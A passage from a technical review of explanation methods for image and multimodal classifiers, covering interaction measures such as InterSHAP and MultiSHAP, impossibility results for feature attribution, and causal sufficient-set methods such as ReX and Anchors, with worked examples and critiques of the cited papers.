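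Four fusion methods combined the lists to predict a patient's risk of death. Concatenation joins the lists and passes them through further layers. Cross-attention weights parts of one input according to the other. Bilinear fusion multiplies numbers derived from the two lists, and gated fusion takes a weighted average whose weights depend on both inputs. Swift and colleagues hid a modality by replacing its list with the average over all patients. The last three columns give each component's share of the total.

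| Fusion method | C-index | Tissue slides | RNA | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 0.636 | 42.2% | 53.0% | 4.8% |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 43.2% | 53.8% | 3.0% |
| Bilinear | 0.819 | 36.8% | 59.5% | 3.7% |
| Gated | 0.807 | 43.7% | 51.8% | 4.5% |

The three better networks did not have larger interactions than the weakest one. Swift and colleagues conclude that the networks mostly add up the signals from the slides and the RNA, so separate explanations of the two inputs remain valid. They also report that interaction decreased as performance improved, but four networks are weak evidence for such a relationship. In a separate cross-validation, the concatenation network had an average share of 1.05%, which would move it from the highest in the table to the lowest.

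The paper's worked example contains an error. It uses the same four scores as the example above, but lists 0.425 for the slides, 0.6 for RNA and 0.025 for the interaction. The paper's formula gives 0.625 for RNA, so the two Shapley values already add up to 1.05. The printed formula for the share also uses only half of the interaction and adds that half to the Shapley values. This gives 0.025 / 1.075, or 2.3%, while the original definition gives 4.8%.

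If the program used the printed formula, the interaction shares in the table would be roughly 6% to 10% under the original definition. But the program may have used the original definition, because a test on artificial XOR data gave 99.7%. Neither input has an effect alone in such data, so the original definition would give 100% and the printed formula 33%. The interaction in the table is fairly small whichever one the program used.

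The low interaction share for bilinear fusion is possible even though the method multiplies its inputs, because a product can be almost additive near the fill values. Suppose the score is the product of one number from the slides and one from the RNA. The patient's numbers are 11 and 12, and a missing number is filled with the average, which is 10 for both. The score is 100 with neither input, 110 with the slides only, 120 with the RNA only and 132 with both. The interaction is 2 out of a total change of 32, or 6%. With a fill of zero, the first three scores are 0, and the interaction share is 100%.

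Swift and colleagues saw a similar effect in the cross-attention network. The interaction share was 3.03% when they filled with the average, 3.51% with values from other patients, and 12.13% with zeros. They suspect that zeros produce inputs unlike any real patient's, and warn that high interaction values in other studies may have the same cause.

An additive network also doesn't show that slides and RNA carry separate biological information, since averaging two copies of the same information is additive too. Swift and colleagues trained the network for each input separately, and suggest that training them together might produce more interaction.

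### Interactions between patches and words

InterSHAP gives one interaction for the whole image and the whole record or text, so it can't show which parts are involved. Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, calculate an interaction for every pair of image patch and word:

1. The program picks a random set of the other patches and words to leave visible.
2. It runs the model with the patch and the word both added, with each one added alone, and with neither.
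3. It combines the four scores with the interaction formula.
4. It averages the results over many random sets.

The result is a table with a row for each patch and a column for each word. Each column can be displayed as a heatmap, for example to show where the word "white" interacts with a photograph of two dogs.

The main drawback is computing time. The number of runs grows with the product of the number of random sets, patches and words. With 128 sets, 49 patches and a ten-word question, this product is 62,720, while InterSHAP needs four runs. In Wang and Wang's tests on a laptop, one question about one photograph took 70 seconds. The method also covers only pairs, so it can miss an effect that requires two patches and a word together.

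The printed algorithm draws every set of visible parts with equal probability. This gives the Banzhaf interaction value, not the Shapley interaction value that the paper names. Wang and Wang also mention sampling by set size, which could correct this. Both values are legitimate, but they can differ when three or more parts interact.

Wang and Wang applied MultiSHAP to a model that identifies rare genetic syndromes from facial photographs and a question. They summarise each case with the synergy ratio, the sum of the positive interactions divided by the total size of all interactions. The ratio was 0.54 for a patient with Cornelia de Lange syndrome whom the model diagnosed correctly and 0.46 for another whom it misdiagnosed.

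The ratio is a weak indicator of whether an answer is right. Among questions about everyday photographs, one correct answer had a ratio of 0.41 and one wrong answer had a ratio of 0.62. The averages were 0.517 for the faces and 0.515 for the everyday photographs, while symmetric random noise would give about 0.5. The heatmaps may still show which patches and words interact, but the ratio gives little information about that.

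### Logits and probabilities give different interactions

The effects of two inputs can add exactly in logits and still interact in probabilities. Suppose a two-class classifier has a logit of 0 with both inputs hidden, and revealing each input adds 2. The logit is 4 with both visible, so the interaction in logits is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The probabilities are 0.50 with neither visible, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, so the interaction in probabilities is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. The second input adds less because the probability is already close to 1.

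Starting from a different logit changes the result, even though each input still adds 2:

| Logit with neither | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |

Both scales are valid. Logits are closer to how the network combines its inputs, while probabilities show how the number a doctor sees would change. But a reported interaction is hard to interpret unless the paper names the scale. Wenderoth and colleagues use probabilities, so part of the interaction they measure may come from converting logits to probabilities. Swift and colleagues use the logarithm of the risk, because converting it to the risk itself would create interactions that the network had not learned. The interaction shares in the two papers are therefore not comparable.

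The stroke model is additive in log-odds by design, so its scan and record can't interact on that scale. But Herzog and colleagues measured the effect of occlusion as a change in probability, which makes an occluded region look less important in a patient whose record already makes the prediction nearly certain.

Herzog and colleagues found that the Grad-CAM maps were often almost blank when the record contained a strong predictor, such as severe symptoms on admission, and took this as a sign that the model relied less on the scan. The probability scale could also make the maps fade, even if the scan's contribution to the log-odds stayed the same. It is unclear how much this applies to their maps, because the printed Grad-CAM formula leaves the record out of the factor that would cause the fading.

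### Averages over patients can hide or exaggerate interaction

To summarise a whole dataset, InterSHAP averages each main effect and the interaction over all patients before taking absolute values, so positive and negative interactions can cancel. If two patients both have main effects of 0.4 for the image and 0.2 for the record, but interactions of 0.3 and −0.3, the average interaction is zero. The interaction share for the dataset is then also zero, although each patient's own share is 0.3 / 0.9, or 33%. *MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines the dataset share the same way.

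Main effects can also cancel across patients, which exaggerates the interaction's share. If the main effects are 0.4 and 0.2 for one patient and −0.4 and −0.2 for the other, and both have an interaction of 0.05, the interaction's share for the dataset is 100%, although for each patient it is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8%.

Wenderoth and colleagues chose this order of steps so that effects in opposite directions would not inflate the score. For studying individual cases, they recommend a second version that calculates the share for each patient first. Swift and colleagues take absolute values before summing across patients, which prevents cancellation but lets small random effects accumulate.

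An average can also hide a strong interaction in a rare group, even when no effects cancel out. Wenderoth and colleagues trained a network to identify four types of blood-forming cell from RNA and protein data. The interaction share for the whole dataset was 1.9%, but one rare type, which made up 97 of the 7,132 cells, showed a much larger effect. Its average probability rose from 0.007 with both inputs hidden to 0.529 with both visible, and the interaction accounted for 0.45 of this rise.

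Some researchers now train networks to have larger interactions. On a dataset of video and voice recordings of emotions, Chen and colleagues' training method raised the interaction share from 5.2% to 10.3% and accuracy from 85.1% to 86.4%. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a rise in the share from 1.34% to 2.54% on hospital data and presents this as strong evidence that the modalities complement each other better. A larger share alone doesn't show that they do, because InterSHAP doesn't measure whether an interaction improves the prediction. In Wenderoth and colleagues' tests, a network trained on data with no meaningful information had a share of 57.8%.

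Chen and colleagues also counted how often the combined network was right when the separate video and voice predictions were both wrong. This rose from 5.9% to 10.0%, but the increase doesn't prove interaction either. Suppose the video gives "anger" a probability of 0.55 and "fear" 0.45, while the voice gives "sadness" 0.55 and "fear" 0.45. If the right answer is "fear", both predictions are wrong, but averaging the probabilities makes "fear" the highest.

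### What a negative interaction means

Swift and colleagues interpret a negative interaction as redundancy between the modalities, while Wang and Wang interpret it as conflict or redundancy. Redundancy is one possible cause. For example, if a classifier scores "tumor" 0.9 when the scan, the record or both support it, and 0.1 otherwise, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8.

But the inputs in the logit example had an interaction of −0.28 only because the probability was close to its maximum, and they could have contained entirely different information. Conversely, the classifier that averages two copies of the same fact has an interaction of zero, even though its inputs are completely redundant.

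The sign also depends on which class the user explains. With only two classes, the probability of "no tumor" is 1 minus the probability of "tumor", so its interaction has the same size and the opposite sign. For the classifier with an interaction of −0.8 for "tumor", the scores for "no tumor" are 0.9 with neither input visible and 0.1 in the other three cases, which gives 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8. A user who reads the sign as redundancy or synergy would call the same two inputs redundant for one class and synergistic for the other. The user can avoid this by looking at the four scores, which show whether either input alone is enough.

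## What an attribution score guarantees about the model

The four scores used to compute an interaction are measurements that anyone can reproduce by repeating the runs with the same fill. Attributions go beyond such measurements to different degrees.

### What each number means

| Method | What the value is | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | the drop in the score when this fill replaces this region | the effect of another fill, of a smaller change, or of hiding other regions as well |
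| RISE | an estimate of the average score over the masks that show the region | whether hiding the region changes the score of the intact image |
| LIME | the region's coefficient in the best-fitting linear model | whether any linear model fits well |
| KernelSHAP | an estimate of the region's share of a known total | the effect of changing this region alone |

An occlusion value has no sampling error and doesn't depend on how well a surrogate fits. A value of 0.3 means that the classifier's score for the image falls by 0.3 when a black square covers the region. Attributing the whole drop to the region's content is a further inference, because the black square itself may cause part of it. When windows overlap, a pixel's value is the average of several measured drops and may not equal any of them.

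RISE values and LIME coefficients change from run to run, so a small difference between two regions may be noise. Using more masks reduces the noise, but guaranteeing a small error for LIME takes far too many masks to run. Even without noise, a LIME coefficient describes only the best linear fit to the classifier's scores on masked copies of one image, and that fit may be poor. Han and colleagues don't consider the fit a true approximation of the classifier, because the surrogate takes a mask as input while the classifier takes an image.

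KernelSHAP's values add up to the difference between the scores of the intact and the fully hidden image, but this doesn't make any single value a prediction. In this example, a scan has two regions:

| Regions shown | none | A | B | A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

An image region can have a Shapley value of zero even when hiding it changes the classifier's score. Suppose a scan has two regions, A and B, and the classifier's score is 0.5 with both visible, 0.1 with both hidden, 0.5 with only A visible and 0.9 with only B visible. Revealing A raises the score by 0.4 when B is hidden and lowers it by 0.4 when B is visible, so A's Shapley value, the average of these changes, is zero. B's is 0.4, and the two values add up to 0.5 − 0.1, the difference between the scores with both regions visible and both hidden, as they should. Yet hiding A in the intact scan raises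 the score from 0.5 to 0.9.

An attribution score near zero can mean that a feature has no effect or that its effects cancel out, but researchers do read it as "no effect". *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 paper on entry rules for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues concluded that rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's survival result.

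### Four premises and a conclusion

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a user can infer from an attribution how a model behaves near one input. For example, the user may want to know whether making a region slightly brighter would raise the score, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the score at all. Their main theorem has four premises:

1. **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the score of the intact input minus the average score of the fill.
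2. **Linearity.** If the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.
3. **A rich model class.** The model could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones that follow straight lines outside the area near the input. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
4. **A fill away from the input.** At least some of the fill values, which the paper calls the baseline, lie outside the range of changes that the user asks about.

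SHAP meets the first two conditions. The theorem concludes that, in the worst case, no rule that uses only the attribution can do better than random guessing:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with a certain behaviour, that the rule detects that behaviour. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with a contrasting behaviour, that the rule does not detect the first one. A coin flip has 0.5 for both. If a rule detects dependence on a watermark at least 90% of the time in every model that has it, then for some model that ignores the watermark, it gives a false alarm at least 90% of the time.

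To illustrate the proof, suppose the score depends only on the brightness of one region, which is 0.8 in the image and 0.3 in the fill. The user wants to know how the score changes when that brightness varies between 0.7 and 0.9.

| Brightness | 0.3 (fill) | 0.7 | 0.8 (image) | 0.9 | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
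| Classifier 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

Linearity removes the other regions from the calculation, so by completeness the SHAP value equals the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0.3. Brightening the region raises the score of classifier 1 and lowers that of classifier 2, but the region's SHAP value is 0.4 for both. Classifiers 1 and 3 behave identically near the image, but the SHAP value is 0.4 for classifier 1 and zero for classifier 3.

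The proof does the same for any behaviour and any attribution. It uses a model that has the chosen behaviour near the input and follows a straight line outside that range, with a slope that produces the chosen attribution. This theorem concerns the neighbourhood of the input itself, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues shows only that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood.

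### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers the worst case over a class of models, so it shows that a user needs further knowledge before drawing a conclusion from the SHAP values for a particular network, not that those values are misleading. For instance, if the score is known to be linear in the features, the user can determine the direction of a feature's effect from its attribution and whether the feature is above or below the fill.

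The proof covers the usual version of SHAP, which picks values for the hidden features without regard to the visible ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the version that picks values consistent with the visible features, but they haven't proved it.

They also study how often the attribution is wrong on average. One of their models is

output = *a* × x² − x

with *a* drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. The question is whether the output rises or falls as x increases from 1. According to the paper, the sign of any complete and linear attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. But the printed proof leaves out the average of the fill values, and the result doesn't hold for every fill that the stated conditions allow. With a fixed fill of 0.9, for example, the sign is wrong only about 1% of the time.

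Occlusion, RISE and ordinary LIME are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. For the OR classifier, for example, the occlusion values add up to zero, although the score changes by 0.8 between the fully hidden and the intact scan. The user still has no guarantee, because the three classifiers in the brightness example cause the same problem for these methods. A binary mask shows the region only at brightness 0.8 or 0.3, and classifier 1 has the same score as classifier 2 at each brightness. Occlusion and LIME without its penalty therefore give the region 0.4 for both classifiers, and RISE with binary masks gives it 0.5 for both.

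Occlusion does correctly measure something else, the effect of replacing the region with the fill. Bilodeau and colleagues list RISE and Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks among the methods that have outperformed SHAP on many tasks in practice, but they note that nobody has established mathematically when such methods are reliable.

### Tests on trained networks

Networks trained on real data might be easier to explain than the artificial models in the proof. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets: five tables of data and three image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs of objects). They computed attributions for 20 test inputs per network and used them to answer two questions about individual features:

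- Does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it?
- Does changing the feature affect the output more than it does in most other cases?

The correct answers came from running the network on 20 copies of the input, each with the feature changed by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

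The image results are only weak evidence about superpixel explanations. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature and tested a sample of ten pixels. Their version of LIME added random noise to 100 copies of the image instead of hiding superpixels. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the surrogate had far more coefficients than data points, which could explain much of its poor performance. Users of superpixel maps also rarely want to know what happens when a single pixel changes.

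In the tests on tables, SHAP averaged over 100 fills and 500 masks, which takes up to 50,000 runs of the model for one input. But finding the correct answers took only 20 runs per feature, or 200 for an input with ten features.

### Fixing the question and running the classifier

Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend that users first define exactly what they want to know, then run the model on the inputs that would answer it. For example, a program can test whether small changes to a watermark can raise the model's score by randomly changing the watermark's pixels within a set range and checking for a rise in any run. If no change within that range raises the score, the test will never report that one does.

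The test can still miss an effect that occurs only for a few combinations of pixel values. Bilodeau and colleagues limit this risk by assuming that the score can't change too quickly. In their example, ten pixels can each change by up to 5%, the user is looking for a change in the score of at least 1%, and the score never changes by more than the largest pixel change. They calculate that about 20,000 runs detect the effect with a probability of over 90%.

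This number is too low for the worst case because the calculation assumes that the combinations that raise the score lie well inside the tested range. If the effect appears only when all ten pixels change by nearly the full 5%, a random run is 2^10 = 1,024 times less likely to find it, and finding it with 90% probability takes about 22 million runs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the number of runs must rise exponentially with the number of features that change independently, whatever black-box strategy is used.

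A narrower question takes far fewer model runs to answer. If all ten pixels brighten by the same amount, about 11 random runs give a 90% chance of answering correctly, even in the worst case. If the user only wants to know what happens when a particular fill replaces the watermark, two runs give the exact answer, and the difference between their outputs is the occlusion value. Two runs also cover both values of a yes-or-no field in a patient record, with the rest of the input unchanged.

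### Rankings that change after retraining

A direct test gives an answer for one trained network. If a hospital trains the network again with a different random seed, the new version may be just as accurate but rely more on a different region. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit on rankings that are meant to hold for all such versions. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, dated 22 May 2026 and released without waiting for peer review.

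The theorem concerns three properties of a feature ranking:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- **Stable:** the same ranking applies to every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides the order of every pair of features. This differs from completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the sum of the attributions.

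A feature ranking cannot be complete, stable and faithful to each model if two models order a pair of features differently. Suppose one network gives regions A and B importances of 0.5 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.5. A complete ranking must place one region above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both networks, so it contradicts one of them.

Caraker and colleagues argue that disagreement between equally good models is inevitable when features are correlated and interchangeable and training involves chance. They checked the core proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the premise, but not that the premise holds for a particular set of networks. Most of the argument's practical importance depends on how often equally good models disagree.

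The theorem doesn't limit what a user can learn about one fixed network. Caraker and colleagues state that SHAP computes the correct Shapley values for each model. A ranking for a single network can be both faithful and complete, because there is no second network for it to conflict with.

The theorem also concerns importance averaged over many inputs. The preprint argues in a remark that rankings for single predictions are at least as unstable. This assumes that averaging over inputs doesn't change the gap in importance between two features, which is often false. If region A matters in half the scans and region B in the other half, the gap can be wide in every scan but zero on average. The ranking for each scan could then stay the same after retraining, even if the overall ranking changes.

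In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68%. Their remedy, DASH, averages the SHAP values of several separately trained models and reports a tie when features are interchangeable. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the order of two features in the same correlated group flipped 18.7% of the time with single models and 3.7% with averages over 25 models. The average describes what this kind of training tends to produce, so it can hide that the deployed network relies mainly on one of the tied features.

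Some of the preprint's results conflict. For two features with a correlation of 0.9 whose true effects differ by 0.2, one table gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives 0%, apparently for the same setting. The preprint also describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both. These problems don't affect the short proof, but they are a reason to treat the measured rates with caution.

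### Networks with the same outputs

Even a large number of runs on one fixed network can't show how it computes its outputs. Suppose a scan contains some evidence of a tumor in region A and some in region B, and two networks calculate the score as follows:

network 1: score = evidence in A + evidence in B

network 2: score = the larger of the two + the smaller of the two

Networks 1 and 2 give every scan the same score, because they add the same two numbers and the order doesn't affect the sum. But network 2 first compares the regions, which network 1 never does. Every masked image also gets the same score from both networks, so both get the same explanation, and no choice of masks or number of runs can reveal the comparison.

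Local surrogate and perturbation-based methods run the classifier only on a sample of masked images, so two classifiers that agree on those images get the same explanation even if they disagree on others. A classifier may also behave differently on masked images than on unaltered ones, so an attribution score is not direct evidence of how it treats unaltered images.

Access to gradients helps with questions about very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient at the input is always enough to determine whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the change is small enough and the gradient exists. But this gradient doesn't distinguish the two networks either, because it depends only on how the output changes with the input, and in both networks a small increase in the evidence in either region raises the score by the same amount.

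A user needs the weights or the intermediate results to tell networks 1 and 2 apart. Suppose the evidence is 0.3 in A and 0.5 in B, and each network stores these two numbers in two internal units, in the order given in its formula. Both networks then give a score of 0.8. Setting the first unit to zero lowers the score of network 1 by 0.3 and that of network 2 by 0.5. This test doesn't change the image, so it needs no fill for a hidden region, although zero may be an unusual input for the later layers.

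One scan is not enough to interpret the result, because the drop of 0.5 would also fit a network whose first unit stores the evidence in B. On a second scan, with 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B, setting the first unit of network 2 to zero lowers the score by 0.6. The unit therefore doesn't always store the evidence in B, and both results fit a unit that stores the larger of the two values.

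## Explanations that come with a proof

Causal explanations make claims that a single run of the network can check, such as "these pixels alone, with everything else black, still get the label 'tumor'". No number of runs, however, can show how the network computes its output. Anchors, a rule-based relative of LIME, makes a statistical claim about many masked inputs. Certified attribution maps are guaranteed not to change when the image changes by a tiny amount.

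### Pixels that are enough for the label

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define an explanation by two conditions:

- With only these pixels visible and a fixed fill everywhere else, the classifier gives the same top label as for the intact image.
- No smaller set taken from these pixels does the same.

One image can have several such minimal sufficient sets, and they can differ in size. If the fully hidden image already gets the label, the explanation is the empty set. The definition comes from the theory of actual causality, which deals with what caused a particular event. Here the event is the classifier's label, so a "causal" explanation does not identify what caused a patient's tumor.

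Checking the first condition takes one run. Checking the second means ruling out every smaller set, and 1,500 pixels have 2^1,500 subsets. Chockler and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Their tool, ReX, therefore looks for an approximate answer. It ranks pixels by responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel, or zero if there is none. The program estimates the ranking and extracts a set as follows:

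1. It splits the image at random into four rectangular parts.
2. It runs the classifier on every combination of visible parts. There are 15, and one of them is the intact image, so this takes 14 runs.
3. It gives each part a responsibility. A part that is enough alone gets 1, and two parts that are only enough together get 1/2 each.
4. It takes the smallest combination that kept the label and splits its parts into four again. If the label needs two parts, the program keeps one visible while it splits the other.
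5. It stops when a part has fewer than 10 pixels or all four parts have the same responsibility, and divides each part's responsibility evenly among its pixels.
6. It repeats all this from 20 random starting splits and averages the results.
7. Starting from a fully hidden image, it reveals pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns. The revealed pixels are the explanation.

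If each round narrows the search to a quarter of its area, seven rounds reduce 50,176 pixels to about three. Twenty starts then take about 2,000 runs, not counting the last step. ReX looks for a small area that keeps the label, without using gradients, whereas extremal masks look for the highest score with a fixed visible area.

The paper's printed rule for step 3 conflicts with its definition. The rule counts how many other parts the program must hide before hiding a given part changes the label, then divides 1 by that count plus one. This gives 1 to each of two parts that are both necessary, and 1/2 to each of two parts that can replace each other. The definition gives 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second, and the paper's worked example follows the definition.

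### What the search delivers

The returned set is sufficient, because ReX has run the classifier on it and obtained the original label. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't limit this claim, since the claim isn't inferred from attributions. The set may not be minimal, however, because the last step only adds pixels. If region A alone is enough but the ranking puts an irrelevant region C first, ReX returns both.

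Chockler and colleagues describe the sets as very close to minimal on real images. They infer this from the sets' small size, since computing the true minimum is infeasible. To compare tools, they applied step 7 to each tool's ranking. The table gives results on ImageNet photographs for two convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT). The insertion areas are relative to the intact image's score, so they can exceed 1 when a partly hidden image scores higher.

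| Ranking | Set size, ResNet50 | Set size, ConvNeXt | Set size, ViT | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ConvNeXt | Insertion, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

ReX found the smallest sets for all three networks. This measure suits ReX, which builds its ranking to find small sufficient sets, whereas LIME ranks whole superpixels. On the ViT, LIME had better insertion results than ReX for all four image collections in the study, although the paper claims the best insertion results for ReX.

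KernelSHAP's deletion areas were 0.26, 0.41 and 0.35, almost the same as its insertion areas, as a random order would produce. The default settings in this comparison are a more likely cause than the one Chockler and colleagues suggest, which is that KernelSHAP may not suit images. Pihlgren and Främling's version did nearly as well as LIME when it had thousands of masks.

Another test covered part of each photograph with a black patch that didn't change the label. For ResNet50, 97% of the average ReX set lay outside the patch, compared with 89% for LIME and 88% for RISE. KernelSHAP's nearly random ranking reached 92%, so LIME and RISE apparently included more of the irrelevant patch than chance would. ReX took about 6 seconds per image in total, while LIME took about 4 and RISE about 10 just to produce their maps.

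### Several sets for one label

A single sufficient set can give a misleading picture of what the classifier relies on. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, extended ReX to look for several sets that don't overlap. For ResNet50, they found at least two in 3,590 of 3,923 ImageNet photographs, or 92%. The figure fell to 48% when each set also had to reach 90% of the original confidence.

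In one photograph of a tennis player, the network labelled the player's shorts alone "racket" with a confidence of 0.25. Two other sets of pixels, which included part of the racket, reached about 0.23. A user who saw only one of those two would conclude that the network had recognised the racket and miss a likely fault.

Set size also depends on the network. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran ReX on 15 networks and found that the average set ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt to 25% for an Inception network. For every network, the sets were larger on average when the label was wrong. Kelly and colleagues note that virtually every image ReX creates is unlike the training data, and that set size seems to show how well a network handles such images. A set may therefore be small partly because the network handles the fill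 well, and not only because the evidence is concentrated.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) adds two more kinds of set. A necessary set is a minimal set of pixels that changes the label when hidden, with the rest of the image intact. A complete set is a minimal set that keeps the label when shown alone and changes it when hidden.

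For the OR classifier, which needs region A or B, and the AND classifier, which needs both, the sets are:

| Kind of set | OR classifier | AND classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | A alone, or B alone | A and B together |
| Necessary | A and B together | A alone, or B alone |
| Complete | A and B together | A and B together |

These two classifiers have the same Shapley values and the same complete set, but their sufficient and necessary sets differ. The complete set therefore can't replace the other two.

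Keeping the label can be a weak requirement when a classifier has 1,000 classes. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "wash basin" with a confidence of 0.6, and a small sufficient set kept that label with a confidence of 0.04. Kelly and Chockler therefore introduce δ-complete explanations, which must also reach a share δ of the original confidence. With δ = 0.5, the classifier would need a confidence of at least 0.3 in "wash basin" when it sees only the set. The formal definition also requires that level of confidence in the new label when the set is hidden, but the printed algorithm checks only the visible pixels.

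The δ-complete set for the wash basin had a confidence of 0.757, higher than that of the whole photograph. Hiding the pixels in this set changed the label to "toilet seat". To bring the confidence back down to 0.6, the program had to add pixels until 82% of the image was visible. Kelly and Chockler use the term "1-complete" for a complete set that matches the original confidence.

They also applied their algorithms to LIME's rankings. Averaged over three networks and three image collections, sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image with ReX's ranking and 14% with LIME's. The difference almost disappeared for 1-complete sets, which must reproduce the confidence as well as the label and covered 53% with ReX's ranking and 54% with LIME's.

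The algorithm reveals pixels in order of responsibility on a filled image and hides the same pixels in the original. It stops when the classifier gives the first image the right label with enough confidence and no longer gives the second image that label. Computing every kind of set took about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50 and about 16 on Swin_t, a transformer. As with ReX, the sets are only approximately minimal, because finding exactly minimal ones is also co-NP-complete.

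### When a causal explanation equals a logical one

Logic-based methods offer a much stronger guarantee. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. Computing one efficiently requires the classifier to be expressed as an explicit formula, and usually to be linear or monotonic. In a monotonic classifier, if part of the image is enough to produce a label, revealing more of the image can't change that label.

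Kelly and Chockler prove that causal and abductive explanations are equivalent, but only if the causal explanation must keep the label whatever the remaining pixels contain. No program can test this by brute force, because even ten grey pixels with 256 levels each have about 10^24 possible contents. A set of pixels that keeps the label for every content also keeps it when the remaining pixels are black, so it contains a sufficient set for the black fill. (One of the paper's lemmas has this relation backwards.) The converse doesn't hold, so a set that ReX finds with one fill need not be part of any abductive explanation.

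In a photograph of a ladybug, ReX found a set of pixels that ResNet50 labelled "ladybug" when the fill covered the rest. Revealing 10 to 20 more pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt, although ResNet50 labels the whole photograph "ladybug". ResNet50 is therefore not monotonic. A ReX result describes the classifier's outputs for one image and one fill, and doesn't guarantee the same label even when more of that image is revealed.

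### Anchors: a rule that usually holds

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created LIME, introduced Anchors in 2018. Sarpong and Commey describe the two as a local linear model and a local rule, with closely related ways of perturbing the input. For an image, a rule might be "regions A and B are visible". Two numbers describe it:

precision = share of the perturbed inputs satisfying the rule that get the original label

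coverage = share of all perturbed inputs that satisfy the rule

*MAnchors* (2025) defines the program's goal as finding the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. The threshold τ allows for exceptions to the rule, while δ (unrelated to the δ in δ-complete) allows for the chance that the precision estimate is wrong.

Suppose τ is 0.95 and the program hides each region with probability 1/2. For the OR classifier, the rule "A is visible" has a precision of 1. For the AND classifier, its precision is 0.5 because B is hidden half the time, so the rule has to include both regions. Anchors therefore distinguishes the two classifiers, as sufficient sets do.

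The answer depends on how the program perturbs the image. If it hides each region with a probability of 4%, B is visible 96% of the time. "A is visible" then has a precision of 0.96 for the AND classifier and passes the threshold, although hiding B would always change the label. Users can learn little from a stated precision unless they also know the sampling distribution.

The precision of a rule is usually impossible to compute exactly, so the program estimates it from samples. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* describes this for text, where the program keeps the words in the rule and replaces each other word with probability 1/2. An early version of the method, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), uses Hoeffding's bound:

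probability that the observed precision exceeds the true one by *e* or more ≤ exp(−2 × number of samples × *e*²)

For *e* = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this takes about 600 samples. If all 600 get the original label, the true precision is at least 0.95. The default program described in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) uses the KL-LUCB algorithm instead. Its bounds use the Kullback-Leibler divergence and are much tighter for shares close to 1. For a single rule, if every sample gets the original label, such a bound needs only 59 samples, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The program needs more in practice because it compares many candidate rules, and it uses most of its samples on those it can't yet tell apart.

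Under this kind of sampling, a rule with *m* parts has a coverage of 1/2^*m*. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) points out that maximising coverage is then the same as finding the shortest rule. Coverage here doesn't measure how many real inputs the rule fits.

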